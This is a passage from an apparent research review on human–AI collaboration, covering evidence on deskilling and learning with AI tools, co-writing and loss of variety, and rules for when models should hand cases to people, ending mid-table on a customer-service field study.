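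But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. It was not randomised either, and the experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. One study is a reason to investigate further, but it is not enough to conclude that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills.

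### Pupils and programmers learning something new

The evidence on failed skill formation is stronger because it includes randomised experiments with language models. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school pupils one of two versions of GPT-4 for practising mathematics, while a control group used only textbooks and notes. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and "GPT Tutor" had extra instructions designed to protect learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions.

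During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When the pupils later worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the unrestricted version as a "crutch". Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but apparently learned no more, so a teacher who judged the tool by the practice sessions would have greatly overestimated how much pupils learned from it.

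Experienced adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. All could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

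The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the available marks (the paper gives 17 per cent). They did not finish significantly faster on average. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

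The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Screen recordings suggest that programmers with AI learned less because they ran into fewer errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which people had to understand before they could continue.

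The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts. Participants also had no reason to learn Trio beyond the study, while someone who needed it at work might go back and learn it properly. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents require even less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. That harm matters for supervision because people who don't understand code are less able to find its hidden defects.

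Newer models would probably give pupils and programmers more accurate help, but this may not change how much they learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and those using ChatGPT-4. If people learn less because they leave the thinking to the model, a better model could make the problem worse.

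### People can also learn from a model

Customer support is one place where people might learn from a model. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied call-centre staff who used a conversational assistant. According to Shen and Tamkin, the staff resolved 15 per cent more issues on average, and studies of this kind usually find the largest gains among less experienced workers.

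How staff perform when the assistant is unavailable shows whether those same staff have gained or lost skill. Resolving more issues with the assistant doesn't by itself show that they learned anything.

Support staff may learn more than the pupils did, because they can see good replies to the same kinds of problem many times and then see how customers respond. A pupil who copies a solution gets a correct answer but may never find out whether they could have solved the problem alone.

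A model can also teach well by giving hints. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-hint group.

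Other studies find neither lasting benefit nor lasting harm. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same for consultants doing data science, and compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which adds strength only while it is worn.

Teaching is common in everyday use. In their study of Claude conversations, Shao and colleagues found that the model actively taught in 117,544 conversations, or 47 per cent of the sample. A classifier excluded about 30 per cent of the sample because the user was not trying to learn, and the model taught in 67 per cent of the rest. Only 15 per cent of the teaching conversations were about academic work, while health and lifestyle accounted for 18 per cent and software development for another 18.

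Across 19 countries, Claude taught users about equally often however the country ranked on an index of governments' readiness for AI. But users in higher-ranking countries more often tried to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used it directly (−0.46). Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits are uneven. Their worry is reasonable, but they did not measure learning, and the countries can differ in many other ways, such as the work people bring to the chatbot.

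*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether they are forming new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only for small groups over short periods. If AI were eroding learning at scale, the usual data would be slow to reveal it, though the paper doesn't argue that this is already happening.

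### Which habits preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin sorted the programmers with AI by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
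| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

These figures and the 15-point gap imply that the programmers without AI averaged roughly 66 per cent, so those who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people with no assistant. The concept-only group was also faster than everyone except the four who handed over all the coding. The slowest group learned least, which suggests that spending more time on a task doesn't make up for thinking less about it. Similarly, people who typed out the model's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

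The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked good questions may already have been more curious or better programmers, so telling others to ask the same questions might not help them as much. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar association with logic puzzles. People took tests without AI before and after a phase in which they could request its help, and their skills developed less when that help displaced their own reasoning.

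*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was even associated with better performance without AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying requires real skill, so it filters out people who let AI do their practice and admits those who use AI to practise better. Similar practice records can therefore reflect AI use that helps learning or AI use that hinders it.

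The best-supported safeguard is to change the tool, because Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment. GPT Tutor largely removed the harm without relying on pupils to restrain themselves, which is hard to count on. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. An employer who sets aside time for unaided practice should probably expect some people to use AI anyway.

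### Does a lost skill matter if the model is better?

If a model is reliably better than the person, maintaining the person's skill may not justify working without the model. Patients would object if a clinic switched off a better detector to maintain its doctors' skills. But deciding this requires comparing the gain when the model is in use with the loss in the person's performance when it isn't.

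Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without, a gain of 8 points. Suppose that using AI also lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when they work without it, as the Polish figures suggest. By a rough calculation, a clinic that used AI in over 43 per cent of examinations would then find adenomas in more patients than if it never used AI.

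However, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors in such trials may have done worse without AI because they were already used to it. If this lowered their unaided rate by 6 points, the true gain from AI would be only 2 points, and the clinic would need to use it in over 75 per cent of examinations to gain overall. In the Polish centres, detection with AI was 25.3 per cent, above the 22.4 per cent without it but below the 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced, though the difference from the earlier rate could be chance. Zhou doubts that being used to AI explains the trials' results, and would want a closer look at how each trial was designed before accepting it.

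Leaving the AI on all the time would solve most of this problem, provided it rarely fails and nobody relies on the doctor to catch its mistakes. The second condition is harder to meet. If a hospital has doctors check a model's letters but the doctors can no longer spot a wrong dose, it is paying for a check that doesn't work. The hospital should either keep the doctors in practice or stop relying on them to catch errors.

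Not every skill needs this protection. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when a model can supply it, while checking the model's code still requires debugging skill and an understanding of the concepts. By the same reasoning, a doctor could safely forget the standard phrases of a discharge letter but not how to judge whether the treatment makes sense.

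People often learn an important skill by practising an unimportant one. A junior doctor who writes the letter must work out why the diuretic dose went up, but one who only approves the model's draft can skip this. It would be sensible for juniors to write some letters themselves before seeing the model's version, and for the hospital to check occasionally how well they do without it. Senior doctors who learned before these models existed may need less of this, but today's juniors will eventually replace them.

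## Person and model develop the same piece of work together

When a person and a model work on the same text, their contributions merge and become hard to judge separately. Judging them is easier when the model only advises a doctor, for example, because the two answers stay separate and researchers can count how often each was right.

In this arrangement, which computer scientists call mixed initiative, either side may propose, criticise or revise something, or send the work in a new direction. The idea is older than language models. Eric Horvitz published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces in 1999, and *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) treats agents that work with people as mixed-initiative systems. Its software gives a person and an agent a shared workspace, where both can edit the document and send messages at any time.

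They also measure how evenly the two sides share the initiative. A language model picks out the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding. If p₁ is the person's share of those messages and p₂ is the agent's, then:

- initiative entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

The result is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one side takes all the initiative. A 90 to 10 split gives 0.47, whichever side has the larger share. With real users, the average was 0.88 for planning trips but 0.63 for writing the related-work section of a research paper. Users writing that section often had firm views about how to organise the cited papers and had to give the agent step-by-step instructions.

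The balance also depends on how developers set up the agent. In tests with simulated users, entropy for a GPT-4o agent planning trips rose from 0.42 to 0.90 when the agent had to decide first whether to act, send a message or wait.

An even split of the work isn't always desirable, since one side may have little to add. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models involve a person at the right moments. The person and the model each had a marker in a small maze, and the pair succeeded when either marker reached the target. On each turn, the model moved its own marker or gave the move to the person. GPT-5.6 Sol always moved its own marker first when its route was shorter than the person's or the same length. When the person's route was shorter, it gave them the first move 82.5 per cent of the time. Command R, which solved few mazes alone, showed no such pattern.

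Whenever a model let the person move first, it also recommended a direction. This was reasonable, because the models could see the whole maze and the people could see only part of it. However, the only participants were four of the paper's authors, and a maze has a shortest route that anyone can verify, while most documents have no single best version to check against.

### A leaflet in five turns

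Suppose the hospital doctor wants a leaflet for patients who go home with heart failure.

1. The doctor types some notes about medicines, daily weighing and when to call the clinic.
2. The model proposes an outline with one section for each medicine.
3. The doctor accepts the outline, adds a section on weighing and asks for a full draft.
4. The model writes the draft. It points out that the notes give two different weight gains as the reason to call, and uses the lower one.
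5. The doctor shortens the weighing section, likes how it reads and asks for a friendlier title.

The second turn set the leaflet's direction. Working alone, the doctor might have organised it around what a patient does each morning, and then wondered whether the patient can open his pill bottles. Every later change improved a leaflet about medicines, and nobody considered a different kind of leaflet.

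At the fourth turn, it became unclear who had checked what. The model found the conflict between the two figures but had no way to tell which was right. The doctor then read the section for style. A reader of the conversation could think someone had checked the figure, although nobody had compared it with the hospital's guideline.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) found the first of these problems in real use, through interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading the AI's suggestions before they had finished thinking, and then elaborated on the ideas in them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the wording, and they didn't notice that the suggestions had influenced the direction of their writing.

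### An AI partner instead of a colleague

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, but nearly 95 per cent of those working with an agent realised their partner was an AI.

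| Outcome | People with an AI partner, compared with people in human pairs |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Text quality (7-point scale) | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality (7-point scale) | 0.14 points lower |
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text work done by the partner | 58%, against 50% |

In the first row, two people together produced more advertisements than one person with an agent, so the agent added less output than a second person would have. But using the agent avoided paying a second person for 40 minutes of work.

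Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. The human–AI advertisements did about as well as the others on clicks, cost per click and reading time. They argue that better text raised the click rate of the human–AI advertisements by about 1 per cent, but this estimate relies on a correlation between ratings of the text and clicks. The lack of an overall difference matters more, because an advertiser pays for the whole advertisement.

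The experiment measures what happens when an agent replaces a colleague. It can't show augmentation or synergy, because no person or agent worked alone. (An experiment at Procter & Gamble, covered in a later section, did include people working alone.) The agent also dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at choosing images.

*Collaborative Gym* compares the joint work of a person and an agent with the work of the agent alone. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, analyse data or review earlier research. Users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo work in 86 per cent of cases for trips, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for research reviews. Some may have favoured a result because they had helped to make it. But a real gain is plausible, since travellers know what they like and an agent working alone has to guess. It is unknown whether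 the pairs also did better than the person would have alone.

Joint work can also leave a task unfinished. With a limit of 30 steps, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 99 per cent of travel plans alone but only 68 per cent with a simulated user. Making the agent first choose between acting, sending a message and waiting raised the joint completion rate to 94 per cent.

Vats and colleagues describe two systems as examples of people and models with complementary strengths. AdaTest++ uses a person's intuition and a model's analysis to audit language models, and HAILEY supports people in mental health conversations. The paper does not give measured effects for either system.

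### Unclear roles

Poor coordination between person and agent was common, at least with the models of 2024. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of the 150 sessions with real users, and failures to keep track of the situation in 40 per cent. Agents worked without telling the user, failed to say when they had finished, or asked again about things the user had already explained.

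The more serious worry is that an error goes uncorrected because the person and the model both seem to have checked it, as with the figure in the leaflet. This is still only an argument, because these experiments did not record which statements the person had actually verified, and measuring the problem would require that record.

One proposed safeguard is clear turn-taking. Shao and colleagues tested a strict form of it, in which the person and the agent had to alternate and the person's controls were locked during the agent's turn. Twenty travel planners and 20 data analysts compared this with free interaction, and 70 per cent of each group preferred free interaction. Travel planners rated their satisfaction at 3.95 out of 5 with free interaction and 3.55 with strict turns, while the quality of the plans hardly differed. One participant liked being able to step in at any time to guide the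 agent.

These results count against forced alternation, but people can agree on roles without it. The doctor could take responsibility for every figure in the leaflet and leave the layout to the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation between divided labour and better results, which gives this approach some support.

Vats and colleagues also recommend a visible revision history, though the case for it rests on reasoning alone. Recording one is feasible, since Ju and Aral's platform logged every keystroke, message and edit, but they used the logs for research and did not test whether showing them to participants would help. For the leaflet, a history would show who last changed the weight figure and what it was before, but not whether anyone had checked it against the guideline. A mark beside each figure, added by the person who checked it, would show that.

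### The pull of the first idea

Researchers have measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories. One group wrote alone, another could request a three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five such ideas. The interface prevented writers from copying and pasting the ideas.

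The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of two texts out of 100. Stories by people who could request one idea were about 5 per cent more similar to the AI's idea than stories by people who wrote alone. (For writers who had received no idea, the researchers used a random AI idea on the same topic.)

This influence seems to have helped the writers. Six hundred readers rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Access to one idea raised novelty by 5.4 per cent and usefulness, which covered suitability for the audience and potential for publication, by 3.7 per cent. Access to five raised them by 8.1 and 9.0 per cent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and those who had scored high gained little.

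To avoid anchoring on the model's draft, a person can write their own first. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) compared two orders of work on short stories and scientific hypotheses. Quality was higher when the person drafted and the AI finalised the text than when the roles were reversed. But drafting first took people about as long as doing the whole task alone, while starting from the AI's draft saved time.

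In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, both orders produced less varied work than people produced alone, so a person's draft gives limited protection against this if the model then rewrites it. Ju and Aral suggest that teams brainstorm without AI before they use it, but they didn't test this. The doctor and the model could also write separate outlines before comparing them. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this option, since the second party always started from the first party's draft.

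### Many users, similar results

Ideas from an AI can help individual writers while making their stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers with access to one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to the average story in their group. Unaided stories scored about 90 out of 100 on this measure, so the increase was just under 1 per cent. The paper reports it as 10.7 per cent of the range among unaided stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes it as a 10.7 per cent rise in similarity, which makes it sound much larger than it was.

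*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, also found that working with AI reduced variety (g = −0.86, or −0.66 without one outlying result), though this estimate is based on only six experiments from four studies. Ju and Aral's human–AI pairs also wrote more similar advertisements, especially when the person delegated more of the text to the AI.

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen and colleagues define variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, then:

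- variety = (1 − x)²U + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

Here U is the average difference between two unaided works, A between two AI-assisted works, and M between an unaided work and an AI-assisted one. Each weight is the chance of picking that kind of pair.

Suppose two works made without AI differ by 0.50 on average (U), two made with AI by 0.30 (A), and one of each by 0.55 (M). Variety is then 0.50 when nobody uses AI, 0.51 when a fifth of people do, 0.48 when half do and 0.30 when everyone does. A few AI users can increase variety because their work is unlike everyone else's, but as more people use AI, more of the works resemble one another and variety falls. These figures are invented, but several of the curves that Nguyen and colleagues calculated from their data also peaked at partial adoption. They simulated adoption by mixing works from different groups rather than observing people choose whether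 to use AI.

This may help explain an apparent exception. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) studied networks that produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network started with the most varied stories but lost variety, while the mixed network gained variety and ended with the most. People in a mixed network still contribute their own stories, unlike a population where everyone writes with the same assistant.

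It also matters who writes the final text. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, when the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing, variety was lower in both tasks. The first arrangement doesn't always preserve variety, since Doshi and Hauser's participants also wrote their own stories, which still became more alike.

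Several suggestions help only if they differ. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request five ideas produced stories almost as similar to one another as those who could request one, because the same short instruction generated all the ideas. Wan and Kalman repeated the experiment with 300 plots from ten invented personas, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 91 for plots from the original instruction.

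The stories people wrote with these plots were no more alike than unaided stories. One analysis even found more variety among the stories of writers offered a single plot, but a more cautious analysis did not confirm this. With only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of variety. It also didn't compare the stories' quality, so we can't tell whether unusual plots help writers as much as conventional ones. In further support, Nguyen and colleagues found that drawing on five models and many personas increased variety in most of their settings.

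A model's suggestions can keep work varied across users only if different users receive different suggestions. If every hospital's model offers the same five outlines for a patient leaflet, each doctor has more choice, but the leaflets may still become similar. That might be fine for leaflets, since patients who move between hospitals benefit from consistent advice. Less variety does more harm to research hypotheses, because an unusual hypothesis may be the right one.

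### Ownership and authorship

People's sense of ownership doesn't necessarily fall when the model takes more initiative. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a system that leads the whole writing process but keeps asking the writer to contribute. Compared with a baseline assistant, it increased engagement and ownership, and both the writers and outside raters preferred its documents. The study covered a moderate number of topics, and expert or creative writers may want less guidance. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to specific passages also improves writers' sense of agency and ownership.

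AI does least harm to a text's perceived authenticity when writers use it early, to explore ideas, according to earlier research summarised in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026). But in *Reactive Writers*, early suggestions also set the direction. A writer's feeling that a text is their own is therefore a poor guide to who contributed what, because they can feel this even when the main idea came from the model.

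*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, a paper that *AnchoredAI* cites, describes people who don't feel that AI-generated text is theirs but still declare themselves its authors.

After rating the stories, Doshi and Hauser's readers learned which writers had used AI and saw the ideas those writers had received. They then rated these writers' claim to ownership at least 25 per cent lower than that of people who wrote alone. Most still considered using AI ethical and the result a creative act, but they wanted writers to disclose their use of AI. Because these ratings measure opinion about authorship and don't show how often co-authors, publishers or courts dispute it, that part of the risk is still argued without data.

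Disclosure can be specific. Vats and colleagues explain that people selected the literature for their review and wrote the first complete draft, and that ChatGPT then gave feedback on language and citation placement. They call the manuscript a product of human and AI collaboration, but list only people as authors. The hospital's leaflet could carry a similar note naming the person who checked the figures.

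## Cases pass between model and person

In a handoff, either the model or the person handles the case at any given time, whereas a doctor and a model writing a leaflet together both work on the same text throughout. If a hospital lets a model send simple discharge letters on its own, it needs a rule for which letters the model passes on, and a doctor who is ready to take them over.

### When to refer a case

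Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer". The system has one part that answers and another, the rejector, that decides whether to use the answer or ask a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the two parts together and derived the best rule for the rejector. If every error counts the same and asking is free, it should refer a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Asking is rarely free, so they also allow for a cost of referral. The rule then becomes:

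- refer case x if L_model(x) > L_person(x) + c(x)

L_model(x) is the expected loss if the model decides, L_person(x) is the expected loss if the person decides, and c(x) is a penalty for referral, which can account for the doctor's time, for example. The simplest measure of loss is the chance of an error, but a hospital could count a wrong dose as ten times worse than a missing test result.

Under this rule, low confidence alone doesn't justify a referral. A model that is only 60 per cent confident should keep a case that the doctor would get right half the time. The expert's accuracy also affects what the model should learn. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the expert classifies one group of cases perfectly. A simple model trained to classify every case does badly, but one that leaves that group to the expert can do well on the rest.

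*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns the rule into a threshold. The model should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/w, where c is the loss from a referral and w is the loss from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 75 per cent. This formula assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong with probability q, the threshold becomes 1 − q − c/w. In the same example, if the person gets 15 per cent of such cases wrong, the threshold falls to 60 per cent, so an organisation that ignores its staff's errors will send them too many cases.

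Suppose a model sorts 1,000 cases. It keeps 800 and gets 16 of them wrong. It refers the other 200 to a person. The model would have gotten 60 of those wrong. The table shows the results if the person gets 30 wrong, and if the person is tired or unprepared and gets 70 wrong.

| Who decides the 200 harder cases | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 16 | 60 | 76 |
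| A person who is ready | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| A tired or unprepared person | 16 | 70 | 86 |

With a person who is ready, the handoff prevents 30 errors but requires 200 referrals, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies about seven referrals. With the tired person, the handoff adds 10 errors and the hospital still pays for the referrals.

### How a handoff fails

Averages can hide unnecessary referrals. Suppose that on 80 of the 200 cases the model would make 10 errors and the person 15. The model should keep those 80, which would lower total errors from 46 to 41 and reduce the person's workload. Referring too often also makes people less careful with the cases that need them, as can happen with approval prompts.

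A handoff can also come too late. The formula treats a case as fixed, but cases change while the model works on them. A customer who has explained the same problem four times is harder to help than one who has explained it once, so the expected loss if a person takes over rises with every failed reply. If the handoff happens only once the model has certainly failed, the case may by then be impossible to resolve.

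Even a well-timed referral fails if the person isn't ready. Engineers had already met this problem with cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over. A driver with nothing to do can become tired and inattentive, and then has to understand the traffic within seconds.

Tiredness also affects experts who work at desks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83 per cent of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. A rule based on a radiologist's average accuracy would refer too few cases to the radiologist at eight o'clock and too many at noon.

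Sorting also changes the person's work. The model keeps the cases that are easy for it, so the person sees only unusual or unclear ones, and fewer of them as the model improves. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers using AI in breast cancer screening to rule out the lowest-risk mammograms before a radiologist sees them. It reports that more than 99 per cent of screening mammograms show no cancer. Ruling out the lowest-risk ones would save a lot of time, but it would also remove most of the normal images that radiologists compare with suspicious ones. People may also lose skill over time.

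A manager can easily mistake this effect for a decline in the person's performance. Suppose the person in the example would have made 24 errors on the 800 easy cases. Their error rate was 54 in 1,000, or 5.4 per cent, before the model arrived. Afterwards it is 30 in 200, or 15 per cent, although they are no worse at any kind of case. If the hospital still uses the old figure of 5.4 per cent in the referral rule, it will greatly overestimate how much a referral helps.

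### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

The rule needs an estimate of the model's chance of error on each case. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the replies with the Brier score:

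- Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent will average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, which matters because an organisation with thousands of cases a day has a financial reason to choose a small model. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, however, so it doesn't isolate how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

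Models do much worse at predicting success on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to solve. They excluded 13, mostly because these were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average predicted chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved nine (10 per cent).

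Nine new results are a considerable achievement, but the forecasts implied 54. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it gives the best chance of success will tend to pick those where it has overestimated that chance. The model also made its forecasts before trying the problems, while a model that has just drafted a letter has more evidence for judging its work.

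The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance (24 per cent), but only 5 of the other 70 (7 per cent). An organisation can use its own records to correct for this overconfidence. If answers marked 80 per cent certain have turned out right 40 per cent of the time, it can treat 80 as 40. This does not help when a model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, as was roughly the case with GPT-5-mini in the experiment on general knowledge and deception described earlier.

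Models also differ in how readily they refer a case to a person at a given level of accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with the accuracy of a simple statistical prediction. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer the case when that accuracy was about 53 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick was equally likely to do either at 92 per cent. A company that replaced one model with the other could greatly change its staff's workload without changing its instructions.

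Instructions can help a model decide when to escalate. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, the share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65 to 87 per cent. They also trained a small model to calculate the expected cost. It chose correctly almost every time when it was given an accuracy figure, but only about 84 per cent of the time when it wasn't and made one up. The main difficulty is therefore estimating the accuracy, since the arithmetic is easy to teach.

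An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks something only a person can supply. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five details removed or muddled. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those details. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the details, but 39 per cent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 per cent.

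In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23 per cent of the missing details. Claude asked about 61 per cent, but nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. Missing a single detail was enough to fail a task, so the fall in solved tasks overstates how poor the models' judgment was. Newer models have since replaced both. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

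Good referral also depends on the person's strengths, and Li and colleagues isolated this part of the rule in a maze experiment. They first tested each model alone. GPT-5.6 Sol took the shortest route through all 50 mazes, while Command R finished 22 per cent of them. The models then played 480 games with a person. The two markers started either equally far from the target or with one two steps closer. The prompt didn't give these distances, so the models had to work them out from the map.

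GPT-5.6 Sol handed the first move to the person only when the person was closer, and two other strong models behaved much the same way. Command R handed it over 42.5 per cent of the time when the person was closer and 55 per cent of the time when neither was. Counting handoffs alone would therefore be misleading, because a weak model can involve people often but at the wrong moments.

The experiment used only four models and four participants, who were all authors, so it can't show that ability causes better handoffs. The models also had access to the person's exact position, whereas a hospital's model lacks information about how tired the doctor is or whether they have treated this condition before. Only 10 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed modelled any uncertainty about the person.

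### Mammograms, customer complaints and security alerts

Radiology has some of the largest deployments, but they mostly use specialised image-reading software rather than language models. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 examinations. The software tagged 57 per cent of them as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert for examinations that the software classified as suspicious but the radiologist did not. The table covers the 260,739 examinations in the group whose radiologists used the software.

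| | Examinations | Women recalled for further tests | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal, but sent to a consensus conference anyway | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
| Safety-net alert accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |

If the software had closed every case it tagged as normal, it would have missed those 20 cancers but spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall. Whether radiologists should keep reading these cases depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against roughly 94 unnecessary recalls. The safety net looks like a much better handoff, since 38 per cent of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer. These figures exclude any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

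*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field test of a language-model agent in customer service on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent on simple, standard enquiries while handling the other chats themselves. On the simple enquiries, chats became about 15 per cent shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not clearly more likely to contact the company again about the same problem.

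Wang and colleagues then compared each kind of handoff with similar chats that people had handled from the start. The durations below are percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

| How the handoff happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
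| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points lower (uncertain) | 0.52 lower |
| No handoff | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

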